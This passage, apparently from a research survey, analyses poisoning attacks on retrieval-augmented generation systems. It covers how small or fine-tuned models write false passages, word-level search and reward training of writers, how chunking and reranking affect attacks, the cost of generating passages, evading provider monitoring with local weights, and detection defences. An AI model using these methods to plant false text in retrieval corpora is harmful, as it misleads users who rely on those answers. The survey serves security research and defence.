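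GPT-4o's lower rate may come from a stricter check rather than worse writing. The attacker's model also judged whether each rewritten text kept its original meaning, and the pass mark was 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3-70B. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama's check passed many texts that kept only fragments of the original. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of attacking model affects the rate, but not whether the difference comes from better writing or more lenient checking. It also includes no small model, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would lose by using one.

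Two differences make poisoned passages easier to write than spam that evades a classifier. A spammer has to keep the message while removing the features that reveal it as spam, and those requirements conflict, whereas a writer of poisoned passages can invent whatever supports the target answer. The classifier also checks the text for signs of harm, while a RAG reader is instructed to answer from it. A capability that matters for evading classifiers may therefore add little to RAG poisoning.

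The finding could apply better to a RAG system that screens passages before the reader sees them. The writer's passage would then have to pass the screen and still mislead the reader, so the requirements would conflict again. A stronger model might handle that conflict better, but the classifier experiments do not test this either.

Sultana and colleagues noticed that the attacking models sometimes set fake news in a fictional scenario, a fault that also appears in some of the passages GPT-4 wrote for PoisonedRAG.

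### A strong writer or a good argument

A high ASR could mean that the writer is strong, or that the argument is good enough for a weak writer to fill in. To separate the two, let $\mathrm{ASR}(d,w)$ be the success rate with argument design $d$ and writer $w$. The benefit of a stronger writer under a given design is

$$\Delta(d)=\mathrm{ASR}(d,\text{strong})-\mathrm{ASR}(d,\text{weak})$$

If the high success rates come from strong writing, $\Delta(d)$ should be large for every design. If they come from the argument, it should be small for designs that specify what the passage must claim, because the writer then only has to supply suitable details.

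The evidence suggests that the argument matters more than the writer. With the writer fixed, better arguments raised ASR by 27 points for GLM-4 and by about 29 for GPT-4. With CorruptRAG's argument fixed, replacing plain insertion with a model's rewording made no difference to ASR in one paper and raised it by 20 points in another. Neither of those comparisons compares a weak language model with a strong one, so they only suggest that $\Delta(d)$ is small.

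*One Shot Dominance*, which introduces AuthChain, comes closest to a direct test. It replaced GPT-4 with open-source models to save money and reports comparable performance. This supports the same conclusion, but open-source models range from under one billion parameters to several hundred billion, so the label "open-source" alone does not establish that a small model is enough.

A good design also supplies skill that the writer would otherwise need. Researchers worked out once how a false passage should deal with the correct answer, and any writer that follows their instructions benefits. With PoisonedRAG, the writer has to find its own way to make a false claim convincing, so a difference in capability can matter more. That may be why a small writer given a good argument can outperform a larger one given only a target answer and a word limit. Fine-tuning is another way to give a small writer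 this skill.

A more direct test would run MONOLOGUE's full design with a larger writer and the same checks. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the nine-billion-parameter writer averaged 68%. Detecting a ten-point improvement on that with 80% power would take about 300 questions per writer, and the three standard test sets together contain 300. Repeating the comparison with passages that only assert the target answer would show whether $\Delta(d)$ shrinks as the design improves, but estimating that change reliably would need a larger sample.

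## Search and fine-tuning as substitutes for a larger model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model can use extra computation to make up for the model's small size. In filtering, the model writes several drafts and the attacker discards the bad ones. A word search tries alternative words in a single draft. Training on a reward changes the model's weights so that its first drafts improve. Filtering and word search take computation for every passage, while training takes more at the start but produces a model that can write passages for many questions.

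Filtering works with any model that returns text. The word search also requires the model's probabilities for alternative words, and training requires access to the weights, so both are easiest with an open-weight model.

### Filtering drafts

PoisonedRAG's retry loop is a simple filter, and it can pass a draft that hedges or sets its claim in an imaginary world. Checks on the text itself can catch these faults. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) uses such checks, with Llama-3-8B writing the passages. Its attack spreads support for a false answer over five short passages per question, most of which only hint at it. The attack rejects any passage that mentions the correct answer, lacks the main terms of the question, or contains hedging or contradictory wording, then regenerates or repairs it. The first of these checks requires the attacker to know the correct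 answer.

Pereira and colleagues tested the attack in 108 configurations, which covered every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, and two reader models. They then used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the ASR on average. The five largest effects were:

| Change to the attacked system | Effect on ASR, in points |
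|---|---|
| Attacker poisons both of two databases, not just one | +11.0 |
| Reader is gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Operator adds a second, clean database | −8.4 |
| Retriever returns five passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Retriever uses links between documents instead of keywords | −6.4 |

Every configuration used the same writer and checks, so the experiment does not measure how much the checks contributed. MONOLOGUE provides better evidence, a ten-point loss when its nine-billion-parameter writer worked without checks.

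Pereira and colleagues attribute the effect of retrieving more passages to weak hints that add up. A simpler explanation is that one of the five passages supports the target answer more openly than the others, and a retriever that returns more passages is more likely to include it. This explanation fits better with Dahal and Xiong's finding that passages which mislead only in combination are rare.

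### Searching over word choices

Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, developed a word search called TPARAG. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The writer model rewrites a genuine passage so that it no longer supports the correct answer. The attacker records which other words the model considered at each position.
2. The attacker creates variants by swapping in some of these alternatives. The swaps affect only words of the same type as the correct answer, such as names or dates.
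3. The attacker drops variants that are not similar enough to the question to compete for retrieval.
4. From the rest, the attacker keeps the variant that makes the writer model least likely to give the correct answer, and repeats the process from there.

PoisonedRAG's test only shows whether a draft passes or fails. A probability is more informative because it can show which of two failing drafts is closer to success. But TPARAG has a weaker goal than PoisonedRAG. The writer makes up a false answer, and the search only tries to suppress the correct one, so the attacker does not control what the system outputs instead.

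Li and colleagues tested four open-weight writers with three to nine billion parameters against GPT-4o as the reader. For each dataset, they used 100 questions, planted five passages for each, and retrieved five per question. They also reran PoisonedRAG with the same four writers. The table shows results on Natural Questions for an attacker without access to the retriever. The passage score is the percentage of planted passages that pass two tests, explained below. Accuracy is the percentage of questions for which GPT-4o's answer exactly matched a correct one, so low accuracy means a successful attack.

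| Writer model | Passage score, PoisonedRAG | Passage score, TPARAG | Accuracy, PoisonedRAG | Accuracy, TPARAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.8 | 77.2 | 66 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 79.0 | 74 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.6 | 76.7 | 72 | 45 |
| Gemma2-9B | 59.0 | 65.6 | 50 | 55 |

Without any attack, GPT-4o's accuracy was 82%. Without retrieval, it was 67%.

The search raised every writer's passage score, lifting the average from 44 to 75 and narrowing the gap between the best and worst writers from 39 points to 13. Scores did not consistently rise with model size. In the PoisonedRAG rerun, Qwen2.5-3B scored twice as high as the seven-billion-parameter model from the same family, and with the search, the largest writer scored lowest.

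### Passage scores and actual answers

The search nearly doubled Qwen2.5-3B's passage score, but GPT-4o answered about as many questions correctly as before. With Gemma2-9B, both the passage score and GPT-4o's accuracy rose, but the attacker wants accuracy to fall.

The passage score is a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the outcome and should move with it. A passage counts if it is more similar to the question than the genuine text it competes with, and if it makes the writer model less likely to give the correct answer than genuine text does. The two tests stand in for the retrieval and generation conditions, but they differ from an ASR in three ways:

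- They count passages, while an ASR counts questions.
- They use the attacker's own model in place of the reader. Each writer therefore faces a different examiner, and the scores of two writers aren't strictly comparable.
- They accept any reduction in the probability of the correct answer. A passage that lowers it from 95% to 80% passes, although a model would still nearly always answer correctly.

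Li and colleagues give the last two as likely reasons why a high score does not always mean a successful attack. In the clearest case, the attacker had full access to the retriever and used Qwen2.5-7B to write the passages. These scored 99.2, yet GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, slightly more than it did without retrieval. GPT-4o may have ignored most of the passages and answered from its training. White-box PoisonedRAG scored 89.8 in the same tests, and accuracy was 83%, one point higher than in the clean system. Across the 13 attacks they ran on Natural Questions, the correlation between passage score and accuracy is only about −0.2, where a perfect proxy would give −1.

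Accuracy is the better measure for comparing writers, because GPT-4o answers the questions in every case. It still falls short of an ASR, since a wrong answer need not be the one an attacker wanted. Averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, without access to the retriever, it was:

| Writer model | Accuracy, PoisonedRAG | Accuracy, TPARAG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.3 | 57.0 |
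| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 45.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 43.0 | 47.8 |

The clean system averaged 81%. The search made the passages from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B much more damaging. The other two writers' results changed so little that chance could explain the difference with 400 questions. Mistral-7B with the search did more damage than Gemma2-9B without it, so in this case the search substituted for a somewhat larger model. Without the search, the largest writer was the best, but the other three did not rank by size.

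Some of the search's apparent benefit may come from its starting material. TPARAG normally begins with the genuine passages the system retrieves for the question, which an outside attacker may be unable to see. Li and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test, giving the writers only the question. GPT-4o's accuracy with Mistral-7B's passages rose from 45% to 68%, and the average over the four writers rose from 58% to 65.5%, the same as the average for the PoisonedRAG rerun. On this dataset, the search therefore gave no overall advantage to an attacker who could not start from the genuine passages, even though the passage scores stayed between 66 and 75.

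At least one figure behind these averages is wrong, so small differences between the averages mean little. For PoisonedRAG with Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, the paper gives an exact-match accuracy of 66 and an F1 of 57. F1 here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, so it can't be lower than the share of exact matches.

### Training the writer on a reward

In reinforcement learning, the attacker has the model write draft passages, scores each one automatically, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring drafts more likely. This requires only a way to score drafts, not examples of good poisoned passages.

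*Confundo* applies this to Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of the smallest model used to write poisoned text in PoisonedRAG. The score rewards text that resembles the question, leads a stand-in reader model to the target answer, reads fluently, and still works if the question is reworded or the text is split in two. The attacker plants one text per question inside an otherwise harmless document, without ever querying the target system.

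Confundo's trained writer reached an attack success rate of 88% on questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama-3-8B as the reader. AuthChain, the best of four earlier attacks in the comparison, reached 54%, although its texts averaged 115 words and Confundo's averaged 31. If the comparison kept GPT-4 as AuthChain's writer, a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed a far stronger model working from a carefully designed argument.

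Confundo trains its writer with a small stand-in reader, but its ASR stayed between 86% and 92% across a range of readers that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. A writer trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, had an ASR of 83% on its training questions and 74% on new ones. A writer trained on the Harry Potter questions reached 78% on the same new NewsQA questions, so an attacker can train a writer once and reuse it on other subjects.

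The untrained Qwen3-0.6B had low success rates. *Confundo* reports, without figures, that larger untrained models showed similar trends. It does not train models of several sizes or compare the trained small model with a leading model given the same instruction. The results show that training greatly improved one very small model, but not how large an untrained model would have to be to match it.

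Removing parts of the reward shows what the training taught. The table gives the ASR on the Harry Potter questions.

| Reward used in training | Retrieved | ASR, Qwen3-8B reader | ASR, Llama-3-8B reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without fluency | 93% | 77% | 72% |
| Without splitting and rewording | 91% | 62% | 59% |
| Without similarity to the question | 66% | 53% | 61% |
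| Without misleading a stand-in reader | 5% | 9% | 6% |

Part of the training served to make the text retrievable, which PoisonedRAG achieves simply by copying the target question. The last row is surprising because retrieval collapsed even though training still rewarded similarity. That writer's texts were also the most predictable by a standard measure of fluency, so training may have shifted its output towards smooth prose unrelated to the question.

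*RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used feedback from the target system to train a small language model to write poisoned passages. The attacker plants passages, asks the target question, and rewards the model if the system returns the target answer. The attacker also rewards wording that resembles the question. With one planted passage, the attack success rate averaged 84% over three datasets and three reader models of seven to nine billion parameters, compared with 40% for the paper's rerun of PoisonedRAG. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger reader, RIPRAG averaged 43% and PoisonedRAG 29%.

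The feedback appears to explain the gain. Lv and colleagues also trained a writer without the feedback and planted three passages per question, with Qwen3-8B as the reader. The attack success rate was 48% on Natural Questions, 76% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS-MARCO, compared with 72%, 82% and 78% for the writer trained with the feedback. PoisonedRAG, which involves no training, reached 52%, 75% and 48% under the same conditions.

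Lv and colleagues estimate that training on such feedback takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting text and querying the system, which could alert whoever monitors it. They also report that the writer model learned prompt injection during training, and part of the sample passage they publish is addressed to the model that will read it. Some of the 84% may therefore come from planted instructions, which take less skill to write than false facts do.

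### Split documents and rephrased questions

In most experiments described so far, each poisoned passage is a separate entry and the test question is exactly the one the attacker expected. Real systems are harder to attack because they usually cut each incoming document into chunks before computing embeddings, and because users word their questions in their own way.

A cut through a poisoned passage can separate the words that get it retrieved from the claim that misleads the reader. How often this happens depends on three lengths, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let $w$ be the length of the passage, $c$ the length of a chunk, and $o$ the overlap, the stretch of text that neighbouring chunks share. If the passage sits at a random position in a long document, and $o\le w\le c$, then

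$$\Pr(\text{no chunk contains the whole passage})=\frac{w-o}{c-o}$$

At least one chunk always contains the whole passage if the passage is no longer than the overlap between chunks, but a passage longer than a chunk is always split.

At about 1.3 tokens per word, a Confundo text has 40 tokens and an AuthChain text has 150. Most of the tests in *Confundo* use chunks of 128 tokens. If those chunks didn't overlap, chunk boundaries would split 31% of Confundo's texts and every AuthChain text. Commercial systems often use longer chunks. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), Microsoft's Azure AI Search recommends 512 tokens with a 25% overlap, and Google's RAG Engine defaults to 1,024 tokens with an overlap of 256. With the Azure settings, chunk boundaries would split none of Confundo's texts and about 6% of AuthChain's.

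Longer chunks also have a drawback for the attacker because they surround a short poisoned text with more harmless material. Confundo's attack success rate fell slightly as chunks grew, while some of the earlier attacks improved.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. With GPT-4o as the reader, PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions was 88.2% in a system that only retrieved passages. It fell to 13.25% when the system also split documents and used a reranker, a second model that reads each retrieved passage together with the question and then reorders the passages. Across all six readers and all three datasets, the same change lowered the ASR from 84–93% to 12–17%.

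They added splitting and reranking together, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Other results suggest that reranking alone does less harm to the attack. In *Confundo*'s tests, a reranker lowered the trained writer's ASR from 88% to 78% and left AuthChain's at about 55%. PoisonedRAG averaged 56% with three planted passages in Lv and colleagues' simpler retrieval set-up, which also includes a reranker.

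The short chunks may explain more of the loss. Nie and colleagues used sizes of 128, 256 and 512 characters. A 128-character chunk holds about 20 words, too few for even the claim in a typical PoisonedRAG passage. At that size, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. All three sizes are far shorter than the commercial defaults, so the fall to 13% probably overstates the effect of splitting in practice.

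In the system without splitting, PoisonedRAG's ASR is 88.2% and accuracy is 32.6%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 20.8% of the answers must have counted as both the target answer and the correct one. This is possible because accuracy only requires the correct answer to appear somewhere in the response, but it makes the starting ASR a generous estimate.

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* found no loss from splitting. Its attack targets a whole topic instead of one question, and most of its central documents fit into a single chunk. In one test on Wikipedia with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, ASR was 41.28% without splitting and 41.30% with it, and it changed by at most 0.4 points in every other setting. This agrees with the formula, since splitting can only harm passages that it cuts.

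Nie and colleagues also built an attack meant to withstand both steps. GPT-4o writes the first draft, and a word-level search then tunes it against stand-ins for the retriever and the reranker, under many ways of splitting the text. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o as the reader, the full system reached an ASR of 92%. When they limited the search to the retriever's score, ASR was 14%. GPT-4o wrote the drafts in both cases, so a strong writer alone did not make the passages robust.

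Rephrasing the question also makes passages harder to retrieve, because the question copied into a PoisonedRAG passage no longer exactly matches the user's wording. In *Confundo*'s tests, rephrased questions reduced the ASR of earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%, but reduced Confundo's by only 7%. When Lv and colleagues had the target system rewrite each question before retrieval, their trained writer's average ASR over two readers and three datasets fell from 81% to 67%.

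### Why untrained small writers score so differently

Seven-billion-parameter writers reached ASRs of 0.79 to 0.99 in PoisonedRAG. The PoisonedRAG rerun by Li and colleagues and the untrained writer in *Confundo* did much worse, but the three tests have little in common:

| | PoisonedRAG's weaker writers | Li and colleagues' rerun | *Confundo*'s untrained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest writer | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 0.6 billion |
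| Reader | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B by default |
| Planted and retrieved | Five and five | Five and five | One and three |
| Score | Questions given the target answer | Passages that pass two proxy tests | Questions given the target answer |
| Documents | Passages planted whole | Passages planted whole | Text inside longer documents, then split |

The metric accounts for much of the gap in the rerun. Qwen2.5-7B's passage score on Natural Questions was just 19.8, partly because only 39% of its passages passed the similarity test. On HotpotQA, only 27% passed, whereas the retriever in the original experiment returned 99% of the passages that LLaMA-2-7B wrote for that dataset. A method that copies the question into every passage should rarely fail on similarity, so the rerun probably built or scored its passages differently. Either way, the low score is weak evidence of how well Qwen2.5-7B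 writes false claims.

These writers could also considerably lower GPT-4o's accuracy, especially on questions it was less able to answer without retrieval. In the PoisonedRAG rerun, its accuracy on PopQA, which asks about less widely known people and things, fell from 92% to between 24% and 42%, depending on the writer. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o answered 94% of the questions correctly without retrieval, its accuracy under attack was between 69% and 91%. PaLM 2 may have been easier to mislead than GPT-4o, but the two experiments share no writer or metric that could test this.

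The untrained writer in *Confundo*, Qwen3-0.6B, had several disadvantages besides its size. It had a plain instruction and one text, which shared the context with two other chunks. In PoisonedRAG, LLaMA-2-7B had two worked examples, retries, a copied question and five passages. Giving Qwen3-0.6B the same aids would show how much of its weakness comes from its size, but *Confundo* compares it only with the trained version of the same model.

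If larger untrained models do just as badly in that setting, as *Confundo* states, the cause is unlikely to be a lack of writing ability. A plain instruction to support a false answer doesn't mention that the system will split up the text or that users will reword the question, so a larger model has no more reason than a small one to prepare for either. An attacker could get some of that preparation by changing the instruction, without training a model.

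## Model access, refusals and cost for the attacker

Even if a small model can write poisoned passages, the attacker still needs a model that will write them, the money to run it, and somewhere to put the text. The provider of a hosted model can refuse the request or notice it. An attacker who runs downloaded weights avoids both risks, but may have to use a less capable model.

### How often models refuse

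Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, took 440 false claims from fact-checking sites in eight regions and asked models to write an article supporting each one. They tested one hosted model, GPT-4o, and three open-weight models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. In the largest test, they rewrote the claims to apply to each of 195 countries. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 63% to 83% of the articles requested in English, depending on the country. The subject of the claim made more difference than the country:

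| Subject of the false claim | Share of English requests the model fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Religious group | 88% |
| Nationality | 86% |
| News agency | 84% |
| City | 78% |
| Country | 77% |
| Political figure | 58% |
| Public figure | 41% |

A judge model classified each response as compliance or refusal. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time, which is accurate enough to trust the difference in refusal rates between cities and public figures. Developers seem to have trained the model to protect people's reputations more than factual accuracy in general.

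GPT-4o, the hosted model, wrote articles only in a smaller test that used the original claims and had native speakers judge the responses. It wrote 77% of the English articles it was asked for about Cameroon, so a hosted model doesn't necessarily refuse most such requests. All four models are older than today's leading ones, which may refuse more or less often.

Khan and colleagues chose claims that could harm society. The claims in PoisonedRAG give wrong answers about real things but seldom accuse anyone, so models would probably refuse them less often, though the study didn't measure this. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit in which models complied with 86% of 109 requests for health misinformation. The audit's title describes the requests as jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat refusals), so the figure doesn't measure how often models refuse a plain request.

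Models also vary widely in how readily they believe a false claim. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed groups of six AI agents in a simulated network, where one agent promoted an invented claim through messages and articles. After ten rounds, an average of 35% of the other agents accepted the claim when they ran Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 94.5% when they ran Qwen3-32B. The agent promoting the claim didn't need a large model, since one running Qwen3-8B also influenced agents that ran other models.

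### Why an ordinary false statement looks harmless

A request for a 30-word passage naming the wrong chief executive of a company contains nothing dangerous. Novelists and quiz writers need plausible false statements, and researchers need thousands of them to test whether models can spot errors. The harm comes from planting the text in a corpus, which happens after the model has answered. A model may also be unable to tell that the statement is false, because the company could have changed its chief executive after the model's training data ends.

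Classifiers that screen requests have the same difficulty. Khan and colleagues ran their requests through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which flagged 4%, 6% and 43% of the English ones as unsafe. They attribute most of the increase from 6% to 43% to a new category for defamation. One of the requests, for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration, does not clearly fit any of the newest version's categories because it concerns an economic trend rather than a particular person.

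A provider could instead check a claim against web search results before letting the model write about it. When Khan and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B, the model produced up to 53% fewer false articles, but it also wrote far fewer articles about true claims, because the search often failed to find clear support. The check would also block fiction unless the provider exempted it, which would again require telling fiction from deception.

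### What a provider can see

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can record every request and answer, along with the account, payment details and timing. The provider can learn more from a series of requests than from any single one. At PoisonedRAG's MS-MARCO average of 2.7 drafts per passage, writing and testing 1,000 passages takes about 5,400 calls, many of them about the same false claim. But a developer testing a RAG system for errors could produce much the same pattern.

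Attackers are also likely to be rare among the people who ask for false statements, so even an accurate monitor would mostly flag other people. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 10,000 accounts making such requests belongs to an attacker, and that the monitor flags 95% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million of these accounts, it would flag 95 attackers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one flagged account in 100 would belong to an attacker. The provider would need further evidence before acting, such as the same text appearing on a public website, but its own records don't show where a customer posts an answer.

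Closing an attacker's model account after the planted text is online may achieve little. In the simulated network, Yu and colleagues silenced the promoting agent halfway through but left its articles in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The other agents kept their memories and could publish articles of their own, which a RAG reader normally can't do. In both systems, though, the planted text remains after the attacker loses access to the model.

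An attacker who runs downloaded weights avoids this monitoring, because the requests never leave the attacker's machine. The developer also can't recall a copy or add a filter to it. The 9-billion-parameter model that did the writing in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* ran this way. An attacker who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company is less hidden, because that company can keep records too.

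### Whether an open-weight writer is a weak one

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

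The gap is larger on other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them at reduced quality. Interconnects, a publication about AI, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has ranged from three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1. It notes that such indices test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools they are trained to use.

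Even if open-weight models trailed closed ones by eight months, the best open-weight models of May 2026 would match closed models from September 2025. PoisonedRAG, the original benchmark, used GPT-4 from March 2023 as its default model for writing poisoned texts. An attacker limited to open-weight models is therefore not limited to weak ones, since the best of them are far more capable than that GPT-4.

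The label better suits models small enough to run on a home computer, which Epoch's four-month figure doesn't describe. The largest open-weight models need server hardware, which the attacker would have to buy or rent. But general benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model writes a 30-word false claim. In the PoisonedRAG test, Vicuna-7B came close to GPT-4 despite being much weaker overall, so an 8-point gap on a general index probably matters little for this task.

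### The price of 1,000 passages

A 30-word claim is about 40 tokens long. Assume that the instruction and question take another 100 tokens, and that a test of the draft takes 150 tokens of input and 10 of output. Each draft then uses 250 input tokens and 50 output tokens, including its test. For $n$ passages with an average of $d$ drafts each, the cost is

$$C = n\,d\,\big(250\,p_{\text{in}} + 50\,p_{\text{out}}\big)$$

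where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. List prices vary widely between models and change often, so take $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens as assumed round figures. With 2.7 drafts per passage, 1,000 passages use 675,000 input tokens and 135,000 output tokens. Each part costs $1.35, which makes $2.70 in total, or about a quarter of a cent per passage. With five passages per question, that covers 200 target questions.

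Less favourable assumptions raise the price without making it a serious obstacle:

- If only one draft in 20 passed the test, the attacker would need about 18.5 drafts per passage under PoisonedRAG's limit of 50, and 1,000 passages would cost $18.50.
- If a reasoning model wrote 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning in every call, the total would be about $57.
- If both prices were ten times higher, the original $2.70 would become $27.

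Running the model on the attacker's own computer mainly takes time. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the 135,000 output tokens would take 45 minutes. A person who needed two minutes per claim would take 33 hours to write 1,000 claims. For claims this simple, the model mostly saves labour, which matters to an attacker with hundreds of target questions but hardly at all to one with a single question.

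### False pages written by hand

An attacker with one target question may need no model. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article from February 2026, Germain describes a page he wrote himself in 20 minutes and put on his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, put him first, and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled, and the other chatbots sometimes flagged the ranking as a possible joke.

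This was easy because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, almost nobody searches for the subject, so the page had next to no competition. Google told Germain that its ranking systems keep search results "99% spam-free", and OpenAI said it disrupts covert attempts to influence its tools, according to SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, which reposted part of the article. Google later extended its spam rules to cover manipulation of AI answers, but testers could still get other invented facts into those answers, as 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути* reports.

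Cases outside demonstrations are more serious, but it is rarely clear who or what wrote the pages:

- Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in China, which found that paid services had spread promotional articles about a smart wristband that doesn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. Since there was no wristband to sell, the case is better evidence of what these services can do than of a seller profiting from them.
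- Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how a real company's fictional website fed Google's AI answers while he was finishing a story for ProPublica. He remarks that fakes which once took considerable effort are now almost instant to make, so a model may well have produced this one.
- Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports tests by a company called Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Sites that impersonated retailers or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that showed such a site warned the shopper away from it.

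Germain's page is therefore the only one of these known to have been written by a person, and he wrote it as a demonstration. It shows that a false page can succeed without a language model, but how often real campaigns are run without one is unknown.

### Writing ability and placement

Experiments on the live web suggest that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a place the system retrieves from. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts about made-up or little-known topics and checked whether ten AI search tools cited them. They used a model to help write the posts and compared sites that the tools often cite with sites that they rarely cite. On five matched pairs of topics, articles on the often-cited sites appeared in answers sooner. The best result from a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog with 40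 posts was still uncited after a week. A model makes extra posts almost free, but in these experiments they couldn't make up for a poor location.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found a similar effect with a single page per topic. They chose 56 topics with little reliable information and varied how visible the hosting site was to search engines. Overall, 31% of answers used or linked to the page, rising to 42.3% when the site had medium or high visibility. If a third of the tests used low-visibility sites, the rate for those was only about 8%, and placement changed the result about fivefold. Replacing GPT-4 with LLaMA-2-7B in PoisonedRAG lowered the average ASR from 0.95 to 0.90. The two studies measured different outcomes, but the difference in scale is large.

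Visibility may also explain why Germain's personal website succeeded where the self-hosted blog failed. Search engines automatically index established sites but may take a long time to find a new one. Guerra and colleagues cite related research that attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked websites in chatbot answers to a lack of competing sources on the topic, not to the volume of disinformation.

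An attacker has a limited number of good places to post, but many are open to anyone. The 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations, depending on the search tool. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms linked to commonly cited domains and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. They also paid a marketing service $14 for 13 posts about a fabricated research topic, and one search tool cited a post within an hour. Each post cost $1.08, about 400 times the estimated cost of generating a short passage, but that price included the writing and comes from a single purchase.

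Topics with more competing sources are harder to poison. Eight of the ten tools cited Liu and colleagues' invented concept within a week, but the other topics "mostly didn't land", according to Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. When good sources already answer a question, the attacker needs a prominent location and an argument that can outweigh them. A small model following a good design can still write that argument, as the one-passage attacks showed, so the prominent location is harder to get.

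An employee who can edit the company's document collection already has the write access that an outsider lacks, and a small model can supply the text for almost nothing. The operator's main remaining defence before retrieval is then the rule on who may add documents.

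## Defences that look for signs of poisoning

After a false passage enters the corpus, the operator can still inspect what the retriever returns and remove passages that look planted. This requires a measurable difference between poisoned and genuine passages. Some differences are in the prose of the model that wrote the poisoned passages, and may change with that model's ability. Others come from how the attack assembles its passages or how many it plants, and these appear whichever model writes them.

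### Perplexity and duplicate removal

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a language model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/20, the passage's perplexity is 20. Garbled text has high perplexity, so a filter can remove passages above some limit.

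Zou and colleagues calculated the perplexity of their poisoned passages and of every clean text in the corpus. Any perplexity limit that caught most of the poisoned passages also removed a large share of the clean texts. White-box passages were only slightly easier to detect, even though word replacement garbles part of them. They suspect the filter failed because GPT-4 writes well and the question placed before its claim is also normal text. It is unclear which model produced the scores, because they name cl100k_base, which is a tokeniser that splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities.

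This filter would probably not work much better against text from a weaker language model. Models of any size write by picking likely words, and Munir and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine-written claims were often more fluent than genuine web text. A very small model might write oddly enough to stand out, but training that rewards fluency, as Confundo's does, can correct that.

Zou and colleagues also tried deleting exact duplicates, which they found by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of every text. The attack success rate stayed the same on all three datasets, whether or not the attacker had access to the retriever, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. If a weak model repeated itself word for word, this filter would delete some of its passages, but the attacker could prevent that by changing one character in each copy.

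### The copied question

Black-box PoisonedRAG copies the target question into every poisoned passage, whereas genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact wording. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector based on this difference. It compares the question with every stretch of the same length in a retrieved passage and removes the passage if any stretch is more than 80% similar.

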